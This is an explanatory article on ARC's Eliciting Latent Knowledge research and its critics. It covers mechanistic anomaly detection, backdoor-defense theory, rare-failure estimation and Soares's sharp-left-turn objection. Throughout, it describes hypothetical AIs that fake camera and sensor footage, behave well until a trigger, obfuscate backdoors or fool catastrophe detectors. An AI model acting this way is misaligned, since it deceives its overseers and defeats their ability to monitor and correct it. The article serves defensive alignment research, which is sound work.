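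Charlie Steiner, commenting on the Alignment Research Center announcement, doubted that the clear questions are as clear as they look, because whether something is "the same diamond" depends on details of how people model the world. A search for plans that look good may find exactly the cases where those details matter. ARC replied that it needed the notion of a clear answer only to judge counterexamples, and that existing methods already failed in cases nobody would dispute. That is enough to reject a method, but certifying one as safe would require saying where the clear cases end.

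### From penalties to reasons

In November 2022, Christiano described a change of approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Over the previous year, ARC had moved almost entirely to the idea that had excited it most in 2021, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. In the comments on the forum copy (paulfchristiano, 2022), he said ARC had begun with simple options that avoided philosophical problems and complicated new machinery. It had now "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

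To motivate the work, ARC researcher Eric Neyman described a real case of misleading footage in *Heuristic Arguments* (2023). OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. A successful grasp and a fake one could produce much the same picture, but for different reasons.

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that arises for a different internal reason than the outputs seen in training. In the vault example, the trainers would find the usual reason why the predictor forecasts an intact diamond. For each new plan, they would check whether the forecast arises for that same reason. They would not need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, because they would only be comparing processes inside the predictor. Christiano was happy to assume that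 the AI's model of the world is as strange as possible, provided that it produces the appearance of stable diamonds. So ontology mismatch, the problem that had worried ARC most, might not matter for this approach.

The Alignment Research Center wanted to find inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. Under the Center's approach, an ordinary-looking camera image could set off an alarm and a very odd one could pass.

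### What counts as a reason

There are two ways to explain why a predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay put. One is that training fitted the predictor to reality, where diamonds stay put. The other, which ARC calls the mechanistic explanation, traces how the predictor's parameters turn its inputs into that forecast. ARC needs a mechanistic explanation. It did not expect anyone to prove one for a large neural network, so it looked for something weaker than a proof.

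This weaker kind of explanation of a model's behaviour is called a heuristic argument, and people can revise it when they notice new considerations. Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu set out the problem of making the idea precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Filan (2023), an interview with Xu, describes the hope that a formal account of such reasoning would make it possible to define a "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

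ARC worked through a small example in Conway's Game of Life. Two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were unrelated, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on

0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%

of time steps. In the example this happens on 0.01%, which is a hundred times as often. The missing consideration is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps and so takes 100 steps to get from A to B. Adding up roughly how often a glider forms in the right place and meets nothing on its way raises the estimate to 0.004%.

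This estimate is still less than half the true rate, and further considerations would improve it. But the argument already shows which part of the computation produces the pattern. If A and B fire 100 steps apart in a new case, one can check whether a glider travelled between them or two separate events happened to have the right timing. For a neural network, the same check would have to run automatically on arguments far too long for anyone to read.

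In late 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" for networks of that kind. It thought causal scrubbing, a method developed by Redwood Research, might provide a different definition that would also work.

### One hacked camera, step by step

Suppose the vault's AI is evaluating a plan under which a robber will hack the camera, make it replay an image of the diamond, and steal the real one. The predictor predicts all of this, so it forecasts footage that shows the diamond still in place.

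Before using the AI, the trainers assemble a large set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in place and almost always does. They search for an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts an intact diamond in them. The explanation might be, roughly, that the diamond's atoms stay where they are and reflect light the same way from one frame to the next, and that the camera records this light. A real network would contain many such mechanisms mixed together.

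The trainers cannot tell which mechanisms are harmless. Even a carefully chosen training set may give tampering some small probability, so the explanation may include tampering as one mechanism among many. They therefore pick a threshold ε that they are confident is larger than the total share of bad mechanisms. If mechanism *k* accounts for a share *pₖ* of the reassuring forecasts, a set of mechanisms *S* is "plausibly good" when

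sum of *pₖ* over *S* ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of all *pₖ*.

For a new plan, they look for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the reassuring forecast. If that set does not explain the forecast, they treat the plan as suspect.

Here is how that would work with ε at 0.1%. The shares are invented for illustration.

| Mechanism behind the forecast of an intact diamond | Share in training | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | New plan that relies on it |
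|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% | No | Accepted |
| The locks stop a thief | 9.95% | No | Accepted |
| A power cut jams the doors shut | 0.03% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone hacks the camera | 0.02% | Yes | Flagged |

The trainers catch the hacked camera without having labelled any hacks, but they also wrongly reject the plan with the jammed doors. ARC gave an extreme example of such a false alarm, in which a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion. Any one of them would then look as suspicious as tampering. ARC considered such errors mild, because the trainers could lower ε or ask the AI for plans whose mechanisms occur in roughly the usual proportions.

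The method also depends on what counts as a part of an explanation. Leaving out a mechanism has to be like dropping a term from a sum. If the trainers could divide explanations however they liked, they could take the normal explanation and add "except in situations like this". The result would still cover almost all of the training data but never the new case, so they would flag every new case.

### When the right plan is itself unusual

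A more serious false alarm occurs if nobody tried to rob the vault during training. A new defence would then be just as novel a reason for the diamond to appear safe as a hacked camera, and the trainers would reject both. Vaniver, a commenter on the forum copy, thought this was the typical case, because people want AI to do new things, such as cure a cancer nobody has cured before, and there is no normal reason for such a patient to recover. paulfchristiano answered that the patient should still *appear on camera* for the normal reason, even if the recovery is new.

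To make that distinction, ARC proposed using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. A new defence changes what happens earlier, but it still keeps the diamond in place, so the readings agree for the same reason. A robber who takes the diamond has to fake both the image and the weight, so the readings agree only because he arranged it.

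The test is to look for an explanation that covers both the sensors' agreement in training and each sensor's reading under the new plan. Under the new defence, any such explanation has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, which also accounts for the agreement. With the robber, one can explain the faked image and the faked weight separately without explaining why they agree, and that is the warning sign. Whether this works depends on details of heuristic arguments that ARC had not settled, so ARC mostly put the idea aside. Christiano said he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this particular fix.

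Ramana Kumar raised a different objection, that the usual explanation might still apply after the diamond is gone because the predictor's idea of a persisting object only resembled the human one during training. Christiano replied that this would matter only if *every* explanation of the training behaviour carried over to the theft, since the test is to find one that does not. He could not construct a concrete case and suspected that none exists. Kumar then called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" about the theft while the usual explanation still applies, and ARC's account seemed to rule out that combination by definition.

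Christiano answered that one can do without the word "knows". If a predictor led to a competent plan for tampering, and no heuristic argument could distinguish that case from the normal one, this would refute the approach. Researchers could also test a finished algorithm on known cases of tampering. This answers the charge in principle, but until somebody defines heuristic arguments precisely, it is hard to tell whether a proposed counterexample is valid.

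The same test might also expose an AI that behaves well only during training. Such a model might decide each time whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and always choose the truth in training. An explanation that replaces this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" covers all of its training behaviour but not its first lie, so the overseers would flag that lie. They could then shut the system down and retrain it, unless the lie had already caused a catastrophe.

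### Can anyone find the explanations?

ARC's plan required it to define explanations, find them for important behaviours, and check whether they cover a given case. Christiano expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and checking cases. Finding explanations was the riskiest step. The plan depends on two questions about efficiency, and the first is about this step.

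Christiano hoped that an explanation would need no more parameters than the model it explains. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. An explanation of why it associates "happy" with "smile" could contain 175 billion numbers and still be useful, because no person would have to read it. A computer could search for the explanation while training the model, improving both step by step.

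However, the Alignment Research Center had its own example of an explanation larger than the model. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation between two sensors might depend on how one particular pattern of 250 cells behaves. Christiano thought a search could still find such a pattern. The pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears reasonably often when the cells start out at random, so a search through random starting positions should find it using about as much computation as the model itself uses.

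This led him to conjecture that finding an explanation is never much harder than finding and running the model. He called the conjecture plausible, though he had neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample. The task is easier in one respect than other interpretability research, which usually aims for explanations that people can understand. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the aim as detecting that something is unusual without understanding all of the model's reasoning. But the explanation must be specific enough to distinguish cases where the diamond is really there from cases where the camera has been hacked. If no efficient search can find such an explanation, Christiano expected other interpretability methods to face the same obstacle.

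### Can anyone tell the mechanisms apart?

The second question is whether two clearly different mechanisms inside a model can always be distinguished with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's main example of why they might not be was the Fermat test, which both primes and Carmichael numbers pass. Christiano listed further cases, most of them reassuring. For instance, in a large Game of Life grid, it is easy to tell whether a glider or some rarer moving pattern set off a detector at the edge.

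The most troubling case was an obfuscated circuit. It starts as a simple circuit that outputs 1 if either A or B is true, and is then scrambled so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can make out its parts. There is an efficient test for which of the two was true, which is to unscramble the circuit and look. But finding that test from the scrambled circuit is hard, so its existence is not much help to someone trying to make an AI safe. Christiano did not count this as a counterexample, since his principle required only that a test exist. He also noted that the scrambled circuit has to contain the secret key used to scramble it, so it takes more bits to describe than the test does.

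ARC decided to work on whether an efficient test for tampering exists before the question of finding explanations, because no honest reporter can be trained without such a test. ARC acknowledged that Christiano's earlier work had mostly assumed the test exists, because the assumption had seemed so uncontroversial. Christiano thought that if the assumption turned out to be true, the reason it was true would more likely than not show that explanations can be found as well.

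His 20% estimate was for a sweeping general principle about all mechanisms, while his 50% estimate in 2021 was for solving ELK by any means, so the lower figure should not be read as a drop in confidence. One fallback, in case the principle is false, was to rely on sensors that are very hard to fool. The Alignment Research Center found this frightening because the most capable AI systems would in effect be motivated to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. Another fallback was to make accidental tampering impossible and then show that any system that tampers on purpose must contain a detectable difference.

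### Backdoors as a test case

ARC turned to backdoors to study the second question in a cleaner setting. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave on a particular input, the trigger, while it works normally on nearly everything else. The normal behaviour and the backdoor are distinct mechanisms by construction, so it is easy to check whether a detection method works. In ARC's version, the defender has to recognise a trigger when it arrives, which should be much easier than working out in advance whether a model has a backdoor. Christiano suggested making the task harder by having the defender commit to a method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. If the defender still won reliably, that would be meaningful evidence that mechanisms can be told apart.

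Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu turned this into a formal game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker has to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender a chance. If the defender has unlimited computing power, success depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, a standard measure of how varied those functions can be. VC dimension also determines whether a program can learn the functions from examples. With limited computing power, the defender can efficiently protect any class that a program can efficiently learn. For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defending is strictly easier than learning.

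The result for circuits in general is negative because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can obfuscate the altered circuit so that no efficient defender can reliably recognise the trigger. This rules out the strongest answer ARC could have hoped for, an efficient procedure that takes *any* finished circuit and detects when a planted mechanism is active. It does not contradict Christiano's weaker principle, because an efficient test does exist for anyone who knows the trigger.

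How much this matters for ELK depends on whether training produces something like an obfuscated circuit. Training by gradient descent involves no attacker using cryptography to obscure the network. ARC also hoped to build its explanations during training, when more information is available than the finished network provides, and the theorem does not cover that case. ARC's later work has studied particular kinds of function separately. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a simple neural network's average output from its parameters with less computation than random sampling requires.

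## Has ARC's programme come closer to an answer?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its plan. He then published three posts about the obstacles he saw, and ARC recommended the posts to its readers. He reported that his colleagues usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at roughly zero. He thought parts of the plan might be impossible, but he objected mostly that ARC was trying to build something enormous and had very little of it so far.

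ARC has since made its aims more precise and proved its first strong results, but those results are about networks with random parameters. Such networks have not been trained, so they contain no knowledge to elicit.

### Facts that have no explanation

ARC wanted an automatic search to build an explanation of a model's behaviour while the model trains. Matolcsi pointed out that a model does some things for no reason that anyone could find inside it. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". One could trace this back to the 2008 election and the events that led to it, but none of that history is in the network. Within the network, the only explanation is that the second word usually followed the first in the training data. Matolcsi called this an empirical regularity.

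Any explanation has to take some facts like this as given. But one could also take it as given that a model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, and attribute that to the training data too. Such an explanation would fit an AI that behaves well only during testing, which is the case ARC most wants to catch. Matolcsi knew of no rule for accepting "Obama" as a brute fact while still requiring an explanation for the good behaviour.

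ARC hoped to avoid needing a strict rule by giving the search a fixed amount of computation and rewarding it for explaining the things that matter most. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to set the reward. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use all its computation working out Newton's law of gravity and never reach the parts of the model that could hide deception. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation only needs to cover as much as the model knows. Matolcsi could not work out what that meant, especially for the tiny networks ARC was studying at the time, which only find the second-largest number in a list.

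### False alarms

Matolcsi also thought that mechanistic anomaly detection would often reject good plans just because they were new, a problem Christiano had raised when he proposed the method. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. Others at ARC agreed that a case this strange would probably cause a false alarm. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when the robber just used a slightly different drill, though he noted that the disagreement was hard to pin down without an algorithm to test.

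ARC proposed a way to tell an unusual defence from a hacked camera, which relies on half-finished tampering looking inconsistent. Removing half the actions from an honest AI's plan may let the robber get the diamond, but every camera will show that it has gone. If the AI faked the footage, removing half its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal.

Matolcsi thought this was clever and supported experiments along these lines. But the test can fail when the robber does the tampering. Suppose an honest AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If half its actions are removed, the robber may take the diamond and fake one camera's picture, while the other camera shows that the diamond is gone. The test then flags the honest AI because the pictures don't match. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

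The same post questions whether anomaly detection would catch an AI that behaves well only until it can safely turn on its overseers. Christiano had expected the first betrayal to stand out, because it would happen for a different reason than the good behaviour before it. But such an AI may do everything, including both the good behaviour and the betrayal, because it helps the AI gain power. One could define "the usual reason" more narrowly, but that would bring back the false alarms.

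### Two replies from ARC

Jacob Hilton, who still works at ARC, defended the research on more modest grounds. He thought the best case for it was that a formal theory of heuristic arguments, ARC's term for explanations weaker than proofs, would very likely be useful for something if ARC could develop it and convincingly apply it to neural networks. This case didn't depend on anomaly detection or any other specific use. Matolcsi replied that ARC would have to deal with empirical regularities even to reach this goal. After thinking it over, Hilton agreed that any realistic safety application would have to deal with them, because the models that raise serious concerns learn from real-world data. He still expected the regularities to be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

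In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC wrote a bolder reply under the same post. ARC had earlier been prepared to accept some logical facts as brute regularities, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain *every* fact about a purely computational system, one that doesn't depend on data from an unknown source. For a chess program playing a known opponent, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out many games. If it fails, it can no longer say that the fact had no explanation.

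The reply also drops the idea of a search that chooses what to explain. ARC now imagines a family of estimators that use different amounts of compute but share a single explanation of the whole model. The explanation would still be about as large as the model, and it should help answer any typical question about it. A very specific question might need a little extra advice, about as long as the question itself. The explanation would leave out details with no structure behind them, and estimators with more compute would calculate more of those details.

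For models that learn from real data, the reply proposes to take simple facts about the data as given and derive the model's behaviour from those. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which takes up very few of the model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not take it as given. An Alignment Research Center overview from June 2026 defends measuring facts about the data while deriving the model's behaviour. Nobody can deduce how many people ask a chatbot for homework help, so developers have to measure it. This is safe unless somebody has poisoned the data, because nothing else has shaped the world's data to fool people, whereas gradient descent may have shaped the model to do so.

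This gives Matolcsi a principled way to draw the line he asked for, but ARC has not tried it on a real model. By the reply's own account, the changes also make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi answered that he no longer followed the work closely enough to judge.

### Competing with random sampling

The estimators in the 2026 reply come from the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that ARC adopted in 2025. The usual way to estimate a model's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs and average the results. According to the principle, a method that reads the model's structure can do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

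ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this would matter for safety. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a slow and careful system that outputs 1 if an AI's action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Its average output is the probability of a catastrophe, and the developers want to train the AI to make that number smaller. Now suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the AI and the detector shows that the three conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

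10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

To state the principle formally, let *M* be a network architecture with parameters θ, and let *M*(*c*, *x*) be its output, where *c* specifies a question about the network and *x* is a random input. For every architecture there should be an estimator *G*, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

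- *G* takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- *G*'s squared error, averaged over random questions, is no larger than the error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

- *G* is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, *G* has to match 10,000 random runs. The questions are random because an explanation written for one known question could just contain the answer.

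ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may never assume that cases it has not checked resemble the cases it has. Suppose a simple argument from the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ and move to 1 only if it had an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1. The rule is strict because an AI that intends to deceive its developers may behave perfectly on every input they test.

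The principle requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If a circuit depends on only ten input bits and happens to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 possible cases, one can find that percentage only by checking cases. ARC expects mechanistic estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle does not guarantee this.

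### The two bets behind the principle

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. Mathematics gives it some support. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, but treating primes as randomly scattered with their known density gives a reason to expect it.

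Matolcsi doubted this bet and raised the Hadamard conjecture as a difficult case for it. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that width, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

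The second bet is Christiano's older conjecture that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. He now gives this less than even odds. ARC has a version of the matching sampling principle that includes the conjecture. In this version, an algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation in time proportional to the training time. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

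### Estimating rare failures

ARC's first experiments on estimation came before the principle and went less well. They tried to estimate how often a model does something too rare to show up in tests, a problem called low-probability estimation. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) gives the example of developers who can run an AI on only 10,000 inputs. If they see no catastrophe, the true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and they cannot find out which by sampling. The difference matters because conditions change after testing. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes an AI that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

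Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined a small version of the problem. Given a language model *M*, a distribution *D* of inputs and a target word *t*, the task is to estimate

Pr[M(x) = t] for x drawn from D.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two kinds of method for estimating the probability that a model produces a rare word, using models with only one to four layers. Importance sampling looks for inputs that are likely to produce the word, tests more of those, and then corrects for having picked them. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's own ideas, estimates the probability from the values inside the network. Importance sampling did better. Matolcsi, who had contributed to the theory, called this a negative result for ARC's methods, though he did not think the first experiments settled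 the matter.

He also doubted that multiplying small probabilities would work on real inputs. Suppose an AI misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property occurs in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the three were independent, they would occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, which could make the actual rate far higher. This correlation is a fact about people, so nobody could find it by studying the AI unless the AI had learned it.

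A scheming AI might also choose a signal that no estimate would pick up. In an old example from Christiano, the AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factorise yet. Any set of test inputs that people could describe today would give the right factors an astronomically small probability. Training would then barely affect the AI's plan, because the plan would change the estimate too little to detect. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

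### Random networks

The results since 2025 are much stronger, but they concern simpler objects. ARC began with problems such as estimating how much of space lies on the chosen side of every plane in a large random set, and found a mechanistic method that is competitive with sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to multilayer perceptrons, plain neural networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The networks' parameters were left at random values, and their inputs were random noise.

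Their method starts from the known distribution of the noise and works out an approximate distribution for each layer from the one before, without running any input through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of summary numbers. The first are the averages, the next are the variances and covariances, and the later ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer.

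For a network with a fixed number of layers and *n* units in each, the theorem compares the time needed to reach a squared error of about ε²:

| Method | Time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | n²/ε² |
| Cumulant method | n/ε² |

The cumulant method is faster by a factor of *n* if the required ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The proof also assumes that each unit applies a polynomial to its input. Wu and colleagues ran experiments on networks with a more common kind of unit, four hidden layers and a width of 256. The method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage increased as the events to be estimated became rarer, though ARC's critics might have expected the opposite after the language-model experiments.

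Depth is a serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *L* hidden layers of width *n*, its relative error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ. With *K* = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this bound by 8³ = 512.

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public competition to improve on these methods. ARC acknowledged in the announcement that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. The first prize round used 32 layers of 256 units and offered $50,000 of the more than $150,000 in total prizes, according to jamesrahenry's blog post *predicting a network without running*. Contestants may use random sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid it, so a win for sampling would count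 against ARC's view. In *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, AIcrowd promises to re-score earlier entries if the rules for counting computation change significantly. AIcrowd does not appear to have announced official results by early October 2026.

Random networks contain no learned structure to explain, so even complete success on them would not test Christiano's second bet. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of parameters. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining its own collection of tiny networks would be "a huge milestone".

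### What became of ELK in the plan

ARC now aims to estimate how likely an AI is to cause a catastrophe and to train the AI until that estimate is low enough. The June 2026 overview of ARC, written by one of its researchers speaking only for himself, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional extra, "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture and that he cannot say how it would work.

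The new plan still needs a way to tell a safe diamond from a hacked camera. Someone has to define a catastrophe, and ARC acknowledges that an AI smarter than the catastrophe detector could find ways to fool it. The June overview describes a similar problem in choosing the AI's training goal, since developers have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. Its author considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

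Christiano discussed the difficulty in the comments on his announcement. Suppose the estimator is asked how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. Its estimate should rise sharply when an AI starts trying to take over, unless the AI can do so in a way that no investigation would reveal. The estimator could then be perfectly accurate and still give a reassuring answer, because the question was about what people would find. This is the human simulator's mistake again, but here it comes from the question rather than from how training generalises.

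Christiano suggests, as a partial remedy, asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks being able to answer such questions would solve most of the problem but would still be "far from bulletproof". Eventually ARC would have to ask about the causes of what people observe, as it had tried to do with anomaly detection. He has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

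He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of a worst-case solution to ELK, but that estimate had a different goal and no such deadline, so the two are not directly comparable. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

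## Did researchers close to MIRI conclude that the problem is intractable?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a pessimistic critique of ELK in July 2022, in a post about roughly a dozen plans for aligning AI. He expected AI capabilities to jump suddenly, and he thought that a reporter which had worked well until then would probably stop working. Soares did not bring up the human simulator when he discussed ELK, although people often say that MIRI researchers took it as proof that ELK cannot be solved.

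He called the wider problem "normally hard" rather than impossible. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", and blamed this grim outlook on how few people were trying to solve it.

### The sharp left turn

Soares hypothesises that an AI's capabilities will suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not, a jump he calls a sharp left turn. An AI gets constant feedback on its methods, because false beliefs and bad plans tend to fail whatever its goal is, but it gets very little feedback that would correct the goal itself. A rapidly improving AI could therefore get better at almost everything without getting any closer to what its developers wanted.

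His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for most of history their drives had roughly that effect. Then people became capable enough to invent birth control, which let them satisfy the drives without having children.

In an earlier post, Soares had imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues whatever objective the staff describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn, in which its abilities keep working in new situations but its good behaviour breaks down. Soares admitted that his view is awkward to test, since he expects little more warning than people already have. He said that a technical understanding of how intelligence works could change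 his mind.

Soares measures progress by the task of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and keeps doing so after the turn. Diamond is easy to define, as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, yet he thought researchers had basically no idea how to build such an AI. He considered truthfulness a harder target, because defining it requires referring to the operators' state of mind and deciding which translations of the AI's foreign concepts into human ones would count as manipulation. He thought an AI that predictably answered its operators' questions truthfully after the turn would be an enormous advance, because somebody would have learned how to keep a very capable system aimed at a chosen target.

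### Why the reporter might stop working

Soares presented his critique as a dialogue with an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher. He explained that Paul Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He warned that his imaginary researchers were not the real ones and that he had probably misunderstood some of their proposals, so the plan he criticised was not necessarily ARC's.

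In the dialogue, the developers train a reporter alongside an AI approaching general intelligence. The reporter alerts them as soon as the AI starts contemplating deception. A third system then uses this information to provoke the bad behaviour during training, so that gradient descent can remove it. Imaginary Ryan hopes that gradient descent can decode any mind it can create. Soares set aside whether this would be practical and asked only whether it would survive a sharp left turn.

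He first doubted that the new abilities would come from gradient descent. Humanity's technological knowledge grew explosively because people accumulated it in their culture, while their genes stayed much the same. An AI might likewise learn a great deal without changes to its parameters. To adapt this to ARC's vault, suppose the AI spends a night working from its own notes and arrives at a new theory of materials that lets it swap the diamond. Because the plan didn't come from training, the reporter was never trained to recognise it. Even if the developers found out, they might have no quick way to train the plan out of the AI.

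The AI's concepts might also become unreadable. In a hypothetical example, scientists scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They decode most of the visual cortex and find hunger, which they plan to replace with a concern for passing on genes once the animals are clever enough to have that concept. Their methods keep working up to the primates. Then one species invents language and starts doing topology, and the tools that worked on vision are of little help with abstract mathematics. Soares thought the reporter's abilities could collapse in the same way, just when the AI became dangerous.

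But if the reporter does keep up, it can make sense of a very capable and very alien mind, which probably takes a lot of capability itself. Soares thought it quite plausible that the first systems with that much capability would already have taken the turn. In that case the reporter would have taken it too, and the developers would need some way to keep the reporter honest. He saw this as the original problem again.

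These objections would apply even if ARC broke the tie between the two reporters in training by finding a penalty that always favoured the direct translator, provided that the penalty worked only on the AI as it was before the turn. They depend heavily on the turn being sudden, because if the AI's concepts changed slowly enough, the developers could retrain the reporter as they went along.

### How pessimistic were Soares and Yudkowsky?

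Soares sorted the plans by whether they would help with the sharp left turn if they succeeded. He gave rough counts and put ELK in the largest group.

| His judgement of the plan | Plans he placed there |
|---|---|
| Attacks part of the hard problem | About three lines of research that MIRI supported |
| Could help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | John Wentworth's natural abstractions, and perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
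| Might make AI slightly safer if other work solved the hard problem | Current interpretability, and Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation |
| Assumes the hard problem away or tries to avoid it | ELK, truthful AI, and at least seven others |

Soares did not necessarily expect even the plans near the top of this list to work. He thought that, at the past decade's rate of progress, the research MIRI supported would take about a century to give people enough understanding of minds to align them. He wanted many more attempts of that kind, hoping that one would succeed although he doubted each one individually.

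Yudkowsky was at least as gloomy, but he cannot have based that view on the counterexamples in ARC's ELK report, which was published in December 2021. He had already called the situation "incredibly grim" that November and saw no way out through hard work alone, according to a passage quoted in the comments on Soares's post. Some readers thought his April 2022 post about dying "with dignity" was newly announcing despair. As a commenter pointed out, he had said much the same in November, when he advised preparing for some unforeseen piece of luck.

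A passage in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, comes closer to describing the human simulator. He argued that human raters make systematic errors, which an AI can learn along with the rest of their ratings. The learnable mistakes in the 2026 impossibility theorem work the same way. But ARC already doubted that human ratings alone would be enough.

### ARC's replies

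ARC researchers gave differing replies to Soares in the comments. One said Soares had misdescribed ARC's goal. According to this researcher, ARC was not planning to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. ARC wanted honest answers only to narrow questions and was content to leave much of the AI's thinking unexplained.

This researcher described ELK as part of outer alignment, which means finding a training objective that rewards what people want. The sharp left turn falls roughly under inner alignment, which means getting the trained model to pursue that objective, including in new situations. On this account, Soares was criticising ELK for not solving a problem that ARC had never meant it to solve. But the researcher also doubted that anyone could solve the two problems separately, because a good training objective would probably have to use information from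 inside the model, and how it used that information would affect whether alignment kept up with capabilities.

Another comment from ARC went further, conceding that the sharp left turn is a problem for ELK itself if it stops a reporter from generalising from questions people can answer to questions they can't. The commenter suspected that ARC and Soares would disagree about ELK even if no single mistake by an AI could be catastrophic.

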